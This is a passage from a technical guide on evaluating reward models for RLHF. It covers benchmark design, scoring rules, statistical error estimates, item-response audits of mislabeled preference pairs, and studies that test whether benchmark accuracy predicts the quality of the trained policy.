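The standard test gives the reward model neither the user's history nor the rubric. Ma and colleagues leave the history out because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it, but without it a model can't determine what this particular user wants. They attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between personal rubrics and what people generally like. The best score, 75.94%, therefore shows little about how well a reward model can adapt to a person.

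*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the preference into the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each describing a situation in which a different response is best. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, the chosen response is a short, formal definition if the user is preparing legal documents and a long, casual one if the definition is for a talk to teenagers.

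Every response is chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the longest response would therefore be right for one prompt in four, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of any fixed preference for a style or for one model's writing. Among 24 tested setups, the highest accuracy was 49.27% when choosing among all four responses and 69.97% on pairs.

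Zhou and Li used two language models to review the prompts and responses and a third to settle disagreements, and they checked a fifth of the tasks by hand. Still, the labels mainly reflect style. The formal definition of armed robbery opens with "a weapon or threats of violence", which would also cover unarmed robbery, and only later specifies that a deadly weapon sets the offense apart. A lawyer might reject this definition even though its tone is suitable.

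### Choosing a method for each domain

The table lists a suitable method for each domain and what people should still check by hand.

| Domain | Verification method | What people should still check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Unit tests that include unusual inputs | Whether the passing program does what the prompt asks |
| Math with a known answer | Answer key that accepts equivalent forms and units | Rejected answers that may be correct, and the reasoning in the chosen one |
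| Math without a known answer | Majority vote among models from different developers | The reference answer, by solving each problem independently |
| Checkable instructions | Rule-checking program, with all responses from one model | Whether the chosen response also answers the question well |
| Factual questions | Agreement between two judges from different developers | A sample of the agreed labels, using outside sources |
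| Safety | Rubric that states the intended policy | Every item, against that policy |
| Staying on topic | Answers to a deliberately altered question | A sample, for alterations that changed too little |
| Open-ended chat | Several people's votes on each pair | Factual claims in the chosen response, and how often voters agree |
| Several correct answers | Complete list of answers, scored with the Ties rule | Missing or disputed answers |
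| Personal or stylistic preferences | Preference stated in the prompt, with each response best for one prompt | Whether the chosen response is accurate as well as suitable in style |

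## Setting the number of responses, the number of prompts and the score

Once the labels are settled, a builder has to decide how many responses each item contains, how many prompts to include and how to calculate the score. The number of responses alone can change a reward model's score by 20 points.

### Two responses or four

A reward model that guesses is right 50% of the time on pairs but 25% of the time on most of RewardBench 2, where it has to score the one correct response above three others. Malik and colleagues point out that the lower chance level leaves more room for improvement and keeps scores on hard domains further from chance.

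Choosing among four responses is also stricter than choosing between two. If a reward model beat each of the three rejected responses independently with probability 0.9, it would pick correctly 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. With a probability of 0.88, another model would pick correctly 68.1% of the time, so a gap of 2 points on pairs would grow to almost 5.

As on RewardMATH, the three comparisons are not independent in practice, because they all involve the same chosen response, and a model that underrates it will often lose more than one. Random scores, for example, win each comparison half the time, so they would win all three 12.5% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They actually do so 25% of the time, because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest. Losses cluster further because some prompts are harder than others. A model with 90% accuracy on pairs could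 score anywhere from 70% among four responses, if every loss fell on a different prompt, to 90%, if it lost all three comparisons on a tenth of the prompts.

Zhou and Li report accuracy both on pairs and among four responses, using the same models and data. Their best conventional reward model was right on 69.97% of pairs. It picked the best of four responses 49.16% of the time, compared with about 34% if the three comparisons this requires were independent. A reader who compared that 49% with another model's 70% on pairs might think the first model was much worse, even if the two were equally good.

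No formula converts between scores on pairs and scores for choosing the best of several responses, and two models can even change order. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which tests reward models for images and video, Skywork-VL-Reward scores higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on pairs (74.4% to 74.0%) but lower when choosing the best of several responses (46.7% to 48.7%), though both gaps are small enough to be chance. The mismatch is clearer in RMB, where Gemini 1.5 Pro and ArmoRM score almost the same on harmlessness pairs (66.1% and 66.3%) but differ widely on best-of-N lists (29.9% and 49.7%).

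Part of that gap may arise because ArmoRM gives each response one score, while Gemini compares the winner with each loser separately, so Gemini's errors can be closer to independent. A judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would pick the winner over all three losers only 12.5% of the time, half as often as a model that assigned random scores. Zhou and colleagues also use lists of varying length, with at least two losers each, so the chance level differs from item to item. Their overall score averages the pair and list results, which makes it hard to interpret.

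Builders also need a rule for equal scores. Zhou and Li's formula gives credit only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. One small language model that rated each response separately got 43.8% on pairs and 20.0% among four, both below chance, probably because it often gave several responses the same rating. RewardBench 2 apparently gives partial credit for ties, since one published score of 40.3% on 160 prompts works out to 64.5 correct prompts. Malik and colleagues also test each generative model both by asking it to pick the best of four responses and by asking it to rate each one separately, and they report the better result. This gives generative models a slight advantage over conventional ones, which are tested in only one way.

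The extra responses need checking too. If each rejected response has a 5% chance of being as good as the chosen one, 5% of pairs are flawed, compared with 14% of items with three rejected responses. A builder who can't verify all three should use pairs. A later section covers how many responses best predict a trained policy's quality.

### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the prompts it could have used, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the difference. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is

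$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. A score of 40% on the 160 prompts of RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain has an interval of about ±7.6 points, from 32.4% to 47.6%. A score of 66% on PPE's 16,038 human-preference pairs has an interval of about ±0.7 points. With 100 times as many prompts, the interval is only about a tenth as wide. It also covers only the luck of the draw, so it says nothing about errors in the labels.

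The formula gives too small an error when several items share a prompt. PPE's correctness part draws five pairs from each of its 2,555 prompts, or 12,775 pairs if none are missing. At 62% accuracy, treating these pairs as independent gives an interval of ±0.8 points. If the five pairs from a prompt always came out the same way, there would really be only 2,555 observations, and the interval would be ±1.9. The right figure lies somewhere in between, and Miller's clustered standard error finds it by measuring how strongly results from the same prompt move together:

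$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here *s* is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one, *s̄* is the average, *c* runs over the prompts, and *i* runs over the items that share prompt *c*. The formula adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them, so positively correlated results on the same prompt increase the standard error. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, so it needs the same correction.

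Generative reward models add another source of noise, because their verdict on the same item may change from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, two runs of one language model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs on each item reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

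*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

### What this means for close ranks

The standard error of RewardBench 2's overall score combines those of its six domains:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

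For the original Skywork 27B, in twelfth place with 75.8%, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 points if we treat the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy. The 95% interval is ±2.2 points, which covers the scores of every model from seventh to eighteenth place.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, however. Both models faced the same prompts, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Comparing the models item by item removes this shared luck. In an invented example with 500 prompts, model A gets 80% and model B gets 76%:

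| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 365 | 35 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the interval for the 4-point difference would be ±5.1 points, and B might well be the better model. But on 450 of the prompts, the models were both right or both wrong, so only the other 50 can show which is better. With *b* prompts that only A got right and *c* that only B got right, the standard error of the difference is

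$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2}$$

This gives an interval of ±2.7 points, so A is very probably better. The calculation requires each model's result on every item, which a leaderboard of averages does not provide. Builders should therefore publish results item by item.

The same reasoning shows how many prompts a benchmark needs. Let *D* be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a builder needs about

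$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. If *D* is 10%, a 3-point difference takes about 860 prompts and a 1-point difference about 7,800. Miller's own example, which uses slightly different assumptions, comes to 969 questions for 3 points, and he recommends at least 1,000 for any new evaluation. No single domain of RewardBench 2 has even 500. With 160 prompts and a *D* of 20%, a benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points.

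### Combining the domains

RewardBench 2 gives every domain equal weight, whether it has 102 prompts or 495, so one prompt in Precise Instruction Following moves the overall score three times as much as one in Focus. The three smallest domains, Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Math, contain 24% of the prompts but contribute about 86% of the sampling variance in Skywork 27B's overall score. Adding prompts to these three domains would improve the precision of the overall score most.

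The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. The table compares the official mean with two alternatives, calculated from the published domain scores.

| Reward model | Mean of six domains | Weighted by number of prompts | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 88.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.4% | 61.9% |
| QRM-Gemma 27B | 76.7% | 83.0% | 37.2% |
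| Skywork 27B (original) | 75.8% | 81.1% | 40.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second of these four on the official mean but last when every prompt counts equally, because it does well in the small domains and poorly in Focus. Weighting by prompts is hard to justify, since the size of a domain mostly reflects how many good items the builder could produce. Equal domain weights at least rest on a clear assumption, that all six skills matter equally. A developer whose policy will mainly write code or answer factual questions should instead choose weights that reflect that use.

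An average also lets strength in one domain hide weakness in another, which a policy can still exploit during RLHF. Frick and colleagues therefore looked at low scores as well as averages. They took six overlapping categories of PPE's human votes, such as hard prompts, coding and math, and summarized each reward model by a quantile of its six scores. The lowest quantile is the score in the worst category. They found that lower quantiles tended to track the trained policies' results better, as a later section describes.

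They also first rescaled the scores in each category to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. Without this step, a model's worst category would usually be the hardest one. In the table above, all four models score lowest in Precise Instruction Following, so ranking them by their lowest score would use only that domain's 160 prompts. After rescaling, Gemini's weakest domain would be Focus, where its 80.5% is the lowest score among the 21 leading models, while its 61.9% in Precise Instruction Following is the second highest. Even after rescaling, a minimum is noisier than an average, because it tends to select the domain whose score was lowered most by chance.

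### The best-of-K curve

Pairwise accuracy counts every comparison equally, but best-of-N sampling uses only the highest-scoring response. To measure best-of-N performance directly, Frick and colleagues draw *K* of a prompt's 32 responses at random, take the one the reward model scores highest, and record how often it is correct. Repeating this for every *K* from 1 to 32 gives the best-of-K curve.

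Suppose that a prompt has six responses, three right (R) and three wrong (W). From highest to lowest score, model A ranks them W R R R W W and model B ranks them R R W W W R. Both models order six of the nine right-wrong pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Averaging over all possible draws gives these curves:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
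| Model A | 50% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 80% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect model | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model A scores one bad response too highly. When *K* is small, the sample often doesn't include this response. As *K* grows, the response appears more often, and A ranks it first whenever it appears. The falling curve is a small example of overoptimization, which pairwise accuracy cannot show.

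PPE reduces each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the highest point, 60% for A and 100% for B. The end score is the last point, 0% for A and 100% for B. The third number is the average squared error between the correctness of the pick and that of the best response in the draw. Because correctness is either 0 or 1, this equals the average distance below the perfect model's curve, which is 0.53 for A and 0.07 for B. A maximum well above the end score is a sign of overoptimization. On Claude 3 Haiku's responses, for example, InternLM2 7B averaged a maximum of 56.5% across PPE's five tests but an end score of 46.2%. OffsetBias 8B fell much less, from 62.0% to 59.2%.

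### The area under the ROC curve

A developer may want to accept every response above a cutoff score, for example when filtering training data. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well this works by plotting the share of correct responses that pass against the share of incorrect ones, for each possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

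For a single prompt, this area equals accuracy over all right-wrong pairs, and both models in the example above get 0.67. PPE's version applies the same cutoff to many prompts, so it can also detect when scores aren't comparable between prompts. For example, a reward model might order the responses to each prompt perfectly but give wrong answers to one prompt higher scores than right answers to another. Its pairwise accuracy would be 100%, but no single cutoff would separate the right answers from the wrong ones across all prompts.

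PPE detects only part of this problem, however, because it rescales each prompt's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt 10 points too high, the rescaling hides the error. The areas stay within about 2 points of the pairwise accuracies for the reward models that have both. The main advantage of the areas is probably that they use all 32 responses instead of five sampled pairs, which reduces noise.

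### Correlation of model rankings

The human-preference part of PPE records which language model wrote each response, so a reward model's choices give each of the 20 language models a win rate, by which they can be ranked. Frick and colleagues compare this ranking with the voters' ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

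| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Eurus 7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Length baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Skywork 27B has the lowest accuracy of all the reward models and judges in the paper's comparison but one of the highest rank correlations. Its many errors must be spread fairly evenly over the 20 models, so they cancel out over the roughly 1,600 responses it judged from each. The length baseline makes fewer errors, but they consistently favor models that write long answers. Rank correlation detects bias toward particular models, which accuracy misses, but it is a poor guide to the individual judgments that RLHF depends on.

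Frick and colleagues also compare the win rates for each pair of models, a finer test than comparing the overall order. They use three other metrics that concern confidence. Separability is the share of model pairs that the reward model can tell apart with confidence, confidence agreement measures whether it ranks those pairs as the voters did, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. Separability means little by itself. The length baseline reaches 76%, close to Skywork 8B's 79%, but its confidence agreement is only 36%, compared with 88% for Skywork 8B.

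None of PPE's metrics measures whether a reward model's ranking changes when a user rephrases the request. Zhou and Li measure this by wording each prompt in three ways and counting how often all three versions produce the same ranking of the four responses. The large language model Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four at once, was as accurate as their best conventional reward model, but its ranking stayed the same for only 16% of prompts, compared with 58% for the conventional model.

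## Auditing published pairs for wrong labels

Checks before release rarely catch every wrong label. Once a benchmark is in use, auditors can look for the labels the builders missed by examining which response dozens of models preferred in each pair.

### How wrong labels change scores

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's pairs have randomly swapped labels, and that a reward model prefers the truly better response with probability *a*. The model gets a point when it judges a correctly labeled pair well or a mislabeled pair badly, so its expected score is

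$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The models' ranking stays the same, but every gap shrinks by a fifth, so builders need more prompts to detect it. In the previous section, a 3-point difference took about 860 prompts to detect. With these wrong labels, it shrinks to 2.4 points and takes about 1,350.

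Systematic labeling errors do more harm than random ones because some models make the same errors. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 pairs, a careless judge mislabeled 100 by choosing the longer response. Model A ignores length, while model B usually prefers longer responses.

| | Points on 900 correct labels | Points on 100 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 828 | 8 | 83.6% | 92% |
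| Model B | 810 | 70 | 88.0% | 84% |

Model B wins by 4.4 points although it is 8 points worse. Adding more pairs from the same judge would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a general version of this point. A noisy test is guaranteed to pick the same best model as a clean one only if the errors are uniform and symmetric, meaning that every item and every wrong answer is equally likely to be affected. In one of its experiments, 42% asymmetric label noise led to choosing a classifier whose true accuracy was 18% below the best available. Few benchmarks are that noisy, but smaller errors can matter when models perform similarly. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests for turning questions into database queries, in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

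### How an item response audit finds suspicious labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests. Land also co-created RewardBench 2. They collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models, six of them dedicated reward models. The 114 exclude models whose patterns of right and wrong answers nearly matched another model's.

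Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each test taker is and how each question behaves. Here the test takers are models, and a "right" answer is one that matches the label. For a model with ability θ, the four-parameter curve gives the probability of a match as

$$P(\theta) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(k(\theta-b)\big)$$

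Each item has its own four parameters:

- *b* is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- *k* is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the curve changes around that point.
- *c* is the probability that a very weak model matches the label, which is about 50% on a pair if weak models guess.
- *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the label.

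A hard item with a correct label has a high *b*, but *d* is still close to 1 because strong enough models get it right. If the label is wrong, *d* should be close to 0.

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. They then estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 of the remaining 19,164 items on which generally accurate models matched the label more often. This limits the influence of wrong labels on which models count as strong, but only if most labels in the benchmarks are correct.

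With the abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. Suppose a builder has swapped the labels on the pair about the Moon's phases, so the label favors the explanation that Earth's shadow causes them. In a panel of 30 models, seven of the weakest ten agree with the label, as do four of the middle ten and one of the strongest ten. A curve that ends at 0 can fall from 70% to 40% to 10% and match all three groups, but a curve that ends at 1 can't fall as ability grows, so its best fit is a flat line at 12/30, or 40%.

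The measure of fit is the average log-likelihood, which is the mean logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to each model's actual answer. It is −0.673 for the flat line and −0.536 for the falling curve, so the falling curve fits better by 0.137. Any item that the falling curve fits better is flagged, and items with larger differences rank higher on the review list.

Land and Bikel also tried fitting *d* freely and ranking items by the result. This worked less well, partly because most values ended up almost exactly at 1 and partly because the fit can converge to a poor solution. One mislabeled RewardBench 2 item got a *d* of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but comparing two fits flagged it.

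### How far to trust the flags

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check the flags, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the arguments that strong models had made for and against each label, and had it classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, it classified 95% of the labels on the 200 highest-ranked items as wrong. It classified 81% of all flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

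That 3% is about 550 items, compared with roughly 710 among the flagged ones. By GPT-5.4's standard, the audit therefore missed around two-fifths of the problem items.

The main weakness of these figures is that the method flags labels that strong models reject, and GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, then decides whether the rejections were right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that strong models share. Land and Bikel also read every item with a difference above 0.05, except the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

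For example, one RewardBench 2 prompt asks for at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. No response has ten valid palindromes, but the chosen one has seven and a rejected one has eight. GPT-5.4 agreed with the label, apparently because it relied on other models' incorrect counts.

The method can also flag a correct label if weak models guess and stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. This probably explains the six flags among 165 GPQA questions. A flag alone therefore justifies reviewing an item, but not changing its label.

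Builders with fewer resources can simply rank items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, which gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. The full method needs a fairly large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with 57, but 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

### Which labels the audit flagged most

The table shows the share of flagged items by labeling method, leaving out items removed before the fit.

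| Part of the benchmark | Source of the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat, hard | Inserted errors, human check | 32% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | Rule-checking program, human check | 21% |
| RM-Bench Chat, easy and normal | Inserted errors, human check | 13–15% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | Answer key from an existing test | 14% |
| RewardBench Chat | Stronger model's response against a weaker model's, human check | 13% |
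| RM-Bench Code | Unit tests | 10–12% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | Agreement between two language models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | Answers to an altered question | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | Majority vote among models, human check | 9% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, human check | 7% |
| RM-Bench Math | Answer key | 1–3% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | Unit tests and human-checked solutions | under 1% |

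Labels based on answer keys were the most reliable, provided the key was correct. Labels based on unit tests varied in reliability. RewardBench and RM-Bench take their programming problems from the same collection, but RewardBench's wrong programs contain deliberately inserted bugs, while RM-Bench's are failed attempts by GPT-4o. Some of the flagged code pairs in RM-Bench differ only in presentation.

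RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard chat comparisons all come from the same underlying answers, so the inserted errors can't explain why the hard ones have more than twice as many flags. Hard comparisons differ by pairing a concise correct response with a more elaborate one that contains an error. Someone defending the benchmark could argue that the strong models prefer elaborate answers, which is the bias RM-Bench measures. The audit's statistics can't distinguish this shared bias from wrong labels, because both produce the same falling curve.

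Reading the pairs helps more. In one, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response only restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. Summarizing had removed the answer along with the style, so the label is wrong. In another pair, the rejected recipe for the Indonesian dish opor ayam has a planted error, calling the dish a soup instead of a curry, but it is complete and more authentic. Land and Bikel call that pair subjective. Some of the 32% are therefore labeling errors, but builders would have to read the rest before deciding whether a low score on hard chat pairs reflects bias or good judgment.

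The high share for Precise Instruction Following also needs careful interpretation. It covers 112 of the domain's 160 prompts, and some flagged pairs are ones where the chosen response followed the constraint best but the models preferred a more fluent one. On tasks like counting words, a simple program can be more reliable than the panel.

### Three causes of bad labels

Mechanical rules caused the most errors. Such a rule picks the chosen response by a feature that usually accompanies quality, so the label is wrong whenever that feature points to the worse response. One RewardBench pair asks about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 rated the longer response higher, so it became the chosen one, although it falsely claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The shorter response is accurate. Another pair asks for a Rust function that rounds an average to the nearest integer.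 The chosen program always rounds down and the rejected one rounds correctly, but the unit tests did not detect the difference.

Other errors came from reused datasets. One JudgeBench problem is to calculate how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 meters. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, changed the answer key to 198.7 meters when it turned the problem into a ten-option question, and JudgeBench copied that key. The chosen response gives 198.7 meters and the rejected response gives 202.7, so both are wrong. Reusing labels can also multiply an error within one benchmark. RM-Bench, for example, repeats each label across all the style combinations for a prompt.

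The remaining items have no single best answer. One RewardBench pair contains two slogans for an environmental organization, and "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" is labeled better than a more poetic alternative. An RM-Bench pair contains two Rust functions with identical text. Pairs like these mostly rank lower on the list, which is why precision falls from 95% near the top to 81% over all flagged items, even though the 81% counts subjective items as hits.

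Every generative model had rejected the label on 27 of the items removed before the fit. Land and Bikel judged 22 of these labels wrong and the other five subjective. A builder can find such items without fitting any curves.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 anomaly

A good reward model should disagree with most wrong labels. On the preference benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, far more than any comparable model. The other reward models in the audit agreed with 38%.

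Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model may have trained on benchmark items, or closely related ones, and learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. Its developers used a pool of 40 million public preference pairs, and the benchmarks draw on much of the same material. Alternatively, the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmarks without training it on any test items.

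Both explanations predict high agreement with wrong labels, so the models' answers can't show which is true. Someone would have to search the training data and review how the developers chose the final model, but Skywork hasn't released the data for this generation.

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the developers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and responses for runs as short as five tokens, had a language model review the matches, and found no real contamination. These checks make exact copies less likely but don't rule out paraphrases. The paper also tracks average benchmark scores over successive rounds of data selection, so the team could have favored data that suited the benchmarks, though the paper says the team chose model versions using its own human-checked data.

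On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the Llama model scored 86.5%, while a Qwen model from the same series, of the same size and trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 70.1%. If leaked labels fully explained the anomaly, the Qwen model should have benefited too, unless it memorized less. Testing all eight models in the series on the flagged items could show whether the anomaly comes from the training data or is specific to the Llama model.

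Some of the agreement could arise even if the reward model was never trained on these labels. Most of the strongly flagged items come from RM-Bench, where many labels favor a terse but accurate response. A reward model that penalizes factual errors heavily and gives little weight to completeness would agree with those labels.

The share of wrong labels can also help show whether a reward model's score is too high. Averaged over RM-Bench's four domains, the audit flagged the labels of about 12% of the hard comparisons. If all those labels were wrong and the rest correct, a perfect reward model would score about 88%. If only four-fifths were wrong, it would score about 90%. An experimental Llama version trained on additional pairs scored 93.5%. The estimate is rough, but a score above what a perfect reward model would get suggests that a model has learned patterns specific to the benchmark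 as well as how to judge responses well.

### An audit of the HH-RLHF test pairs

The item response audit needs answers from many models. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used one language model to find suspicious pairs and another to judge them. They checked the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

For each pair, they measured the probability that a 9-billion-parameter language model assigned to the human label, first with the pair alone and then with one of the 15 most similar pairs and its label added. An unusually large change in either direction could mean that the label conflicted with how annotators treated comparable pairs. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that had lowered the probability of its label the most,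 and judged whether either label was wrong.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. When two other language models repeated the review, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The count depends heavily on how strict the judging is, and no human annotators checked it.

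Song and colleagues measured the effect on a model that they had trained with DPO on the original training data.

| Version of the test | Pairs used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,535 | 68.45% |
| All 191 errors removed | 8,344 | 69.19% |
| 142 labels swapped, the other 49 pairs removed | 8,486 | 69.18% |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from the 142 swapped labels. The model agreed with 69% of the corrected labels, and so with 31% of the original ones. The correction therefore adds about 54 correct answers, or 0.6 points.

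Correcting 2% of the test labels raised accuracy by 0.7 points, a small gain but larger than the 0.5 points gained on the original test by cleaning the training data. Wrong test labels can therefore matter in studies of improvements this small. In this case, correcting them did not change the ranking of the four models trained on different versions of the data.

The audit probably found only a fraction of the errors, because Gemini also judged the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of flagged ones. If the random rate holds for the whole test set, about 1,570 labels are wrong and a perfect model would score around 82%, though stricter judges would find fewer errors.

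### Repairing a benchmark

Builders start a repair by ranking the items. They can first list those on which all strong models reject the label or no answer clearly wins, then rank the rest by the comparison of two fits or by disagreement among the top ten models. They may not have to run any models, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page has item-by-item results for 19 test subjects on 350 pairs. The lab also publishes results for 188 subjects on 1,824 items from RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

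People should then review the items from the top of the list without seeing which response is labeled as chosen. They should check factual claims against outside sources and have specialists review specialist questions. They should also review a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many errors the ranking missed and to reduce bias in the corrections. If builders correct only labels that strong models disagree with, those models' scores can only rise, while wrong labels that the models happen to agree with stay in the benchmark.

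If a review shows that the rejected response is clearly better, the builder can swap the labels. If both responses are equally good or equally wrong, the builder should remove the pair. An item with four responses is harder to fix, because the new chosen response must be better than all the others. Builders can also keep doubtful cases in a separate group. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes HLE-Verified as an audit that separates verified, revised and uncertain items.

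The corrected set should have a new version number and a public list of changes, with the old version still available. Otherwise, two papers could report "RM-Bench" scores based on different labels. The list also helps people who have copied items into other benchmarks or training sets.

Finally, the builder rescores every model on the new version. If the item-level results were saved, the builder can recalculate the scores after swapping a label or dropping an item, but needs to run the models again after rewriting a response. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 pairs, correcting the 100 labels raises model A from 83.6% to 92% and lowers model B from 88% to 84%.

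## Testing whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Even with correct labels, fresh prompts and carefully matched responses, a benchmark may not predict which reward model will train the best policy. Testing whether it does requires training policies with several reward models and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. Several teams have done this since 2024 and report correlations from 0.87 to below zero, mostly because their methods differ.

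### How a validation study works

The researchers score several reward models on the benchmark. They then apply each reward model to the same starting policy, with the same prompts, algorithm and settings, so that only the reward model differs between runs. They measure the quality of each resulting policy by human votes, answer keys or another standard that doesn't depend on the reward models being compared. Finally, they correlate the benchmark scores with the policy results. Most studies report Spearman's rank correlation or Pearson's correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

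Each reward model contributes one point to this calculation, however many prompts or votes lie behind it. Small studies therefore give very uncertain correlations. For *n* reward models, an approximate 95% interval comes from converting *r* to *z*, adding and subtracting a margin, and converting the two limits back:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.95. The interval narrows to 0.51–0.90 with 21 models and 0.68–0.84 with 113.

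### Ten reward models and a known true reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues ran the first controlled study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mix of eight public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. To avoid needing human judges, they used each model in turn as the true reward and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a copy's accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs on which it agreed with the true reward.

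To describe how much a policy loses when it trains on a copy, the team defined policy regret. Let *J*(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses, and let the maximum and minimum run over all policies within a fixed distance of the starting policy:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}$$

Regret is 0 for the best policy within reach and 1 for the worst. Nobody can search all the policies within reach, so the team estimated the loss with a simpler quantity, the normalised drop ratio:

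$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

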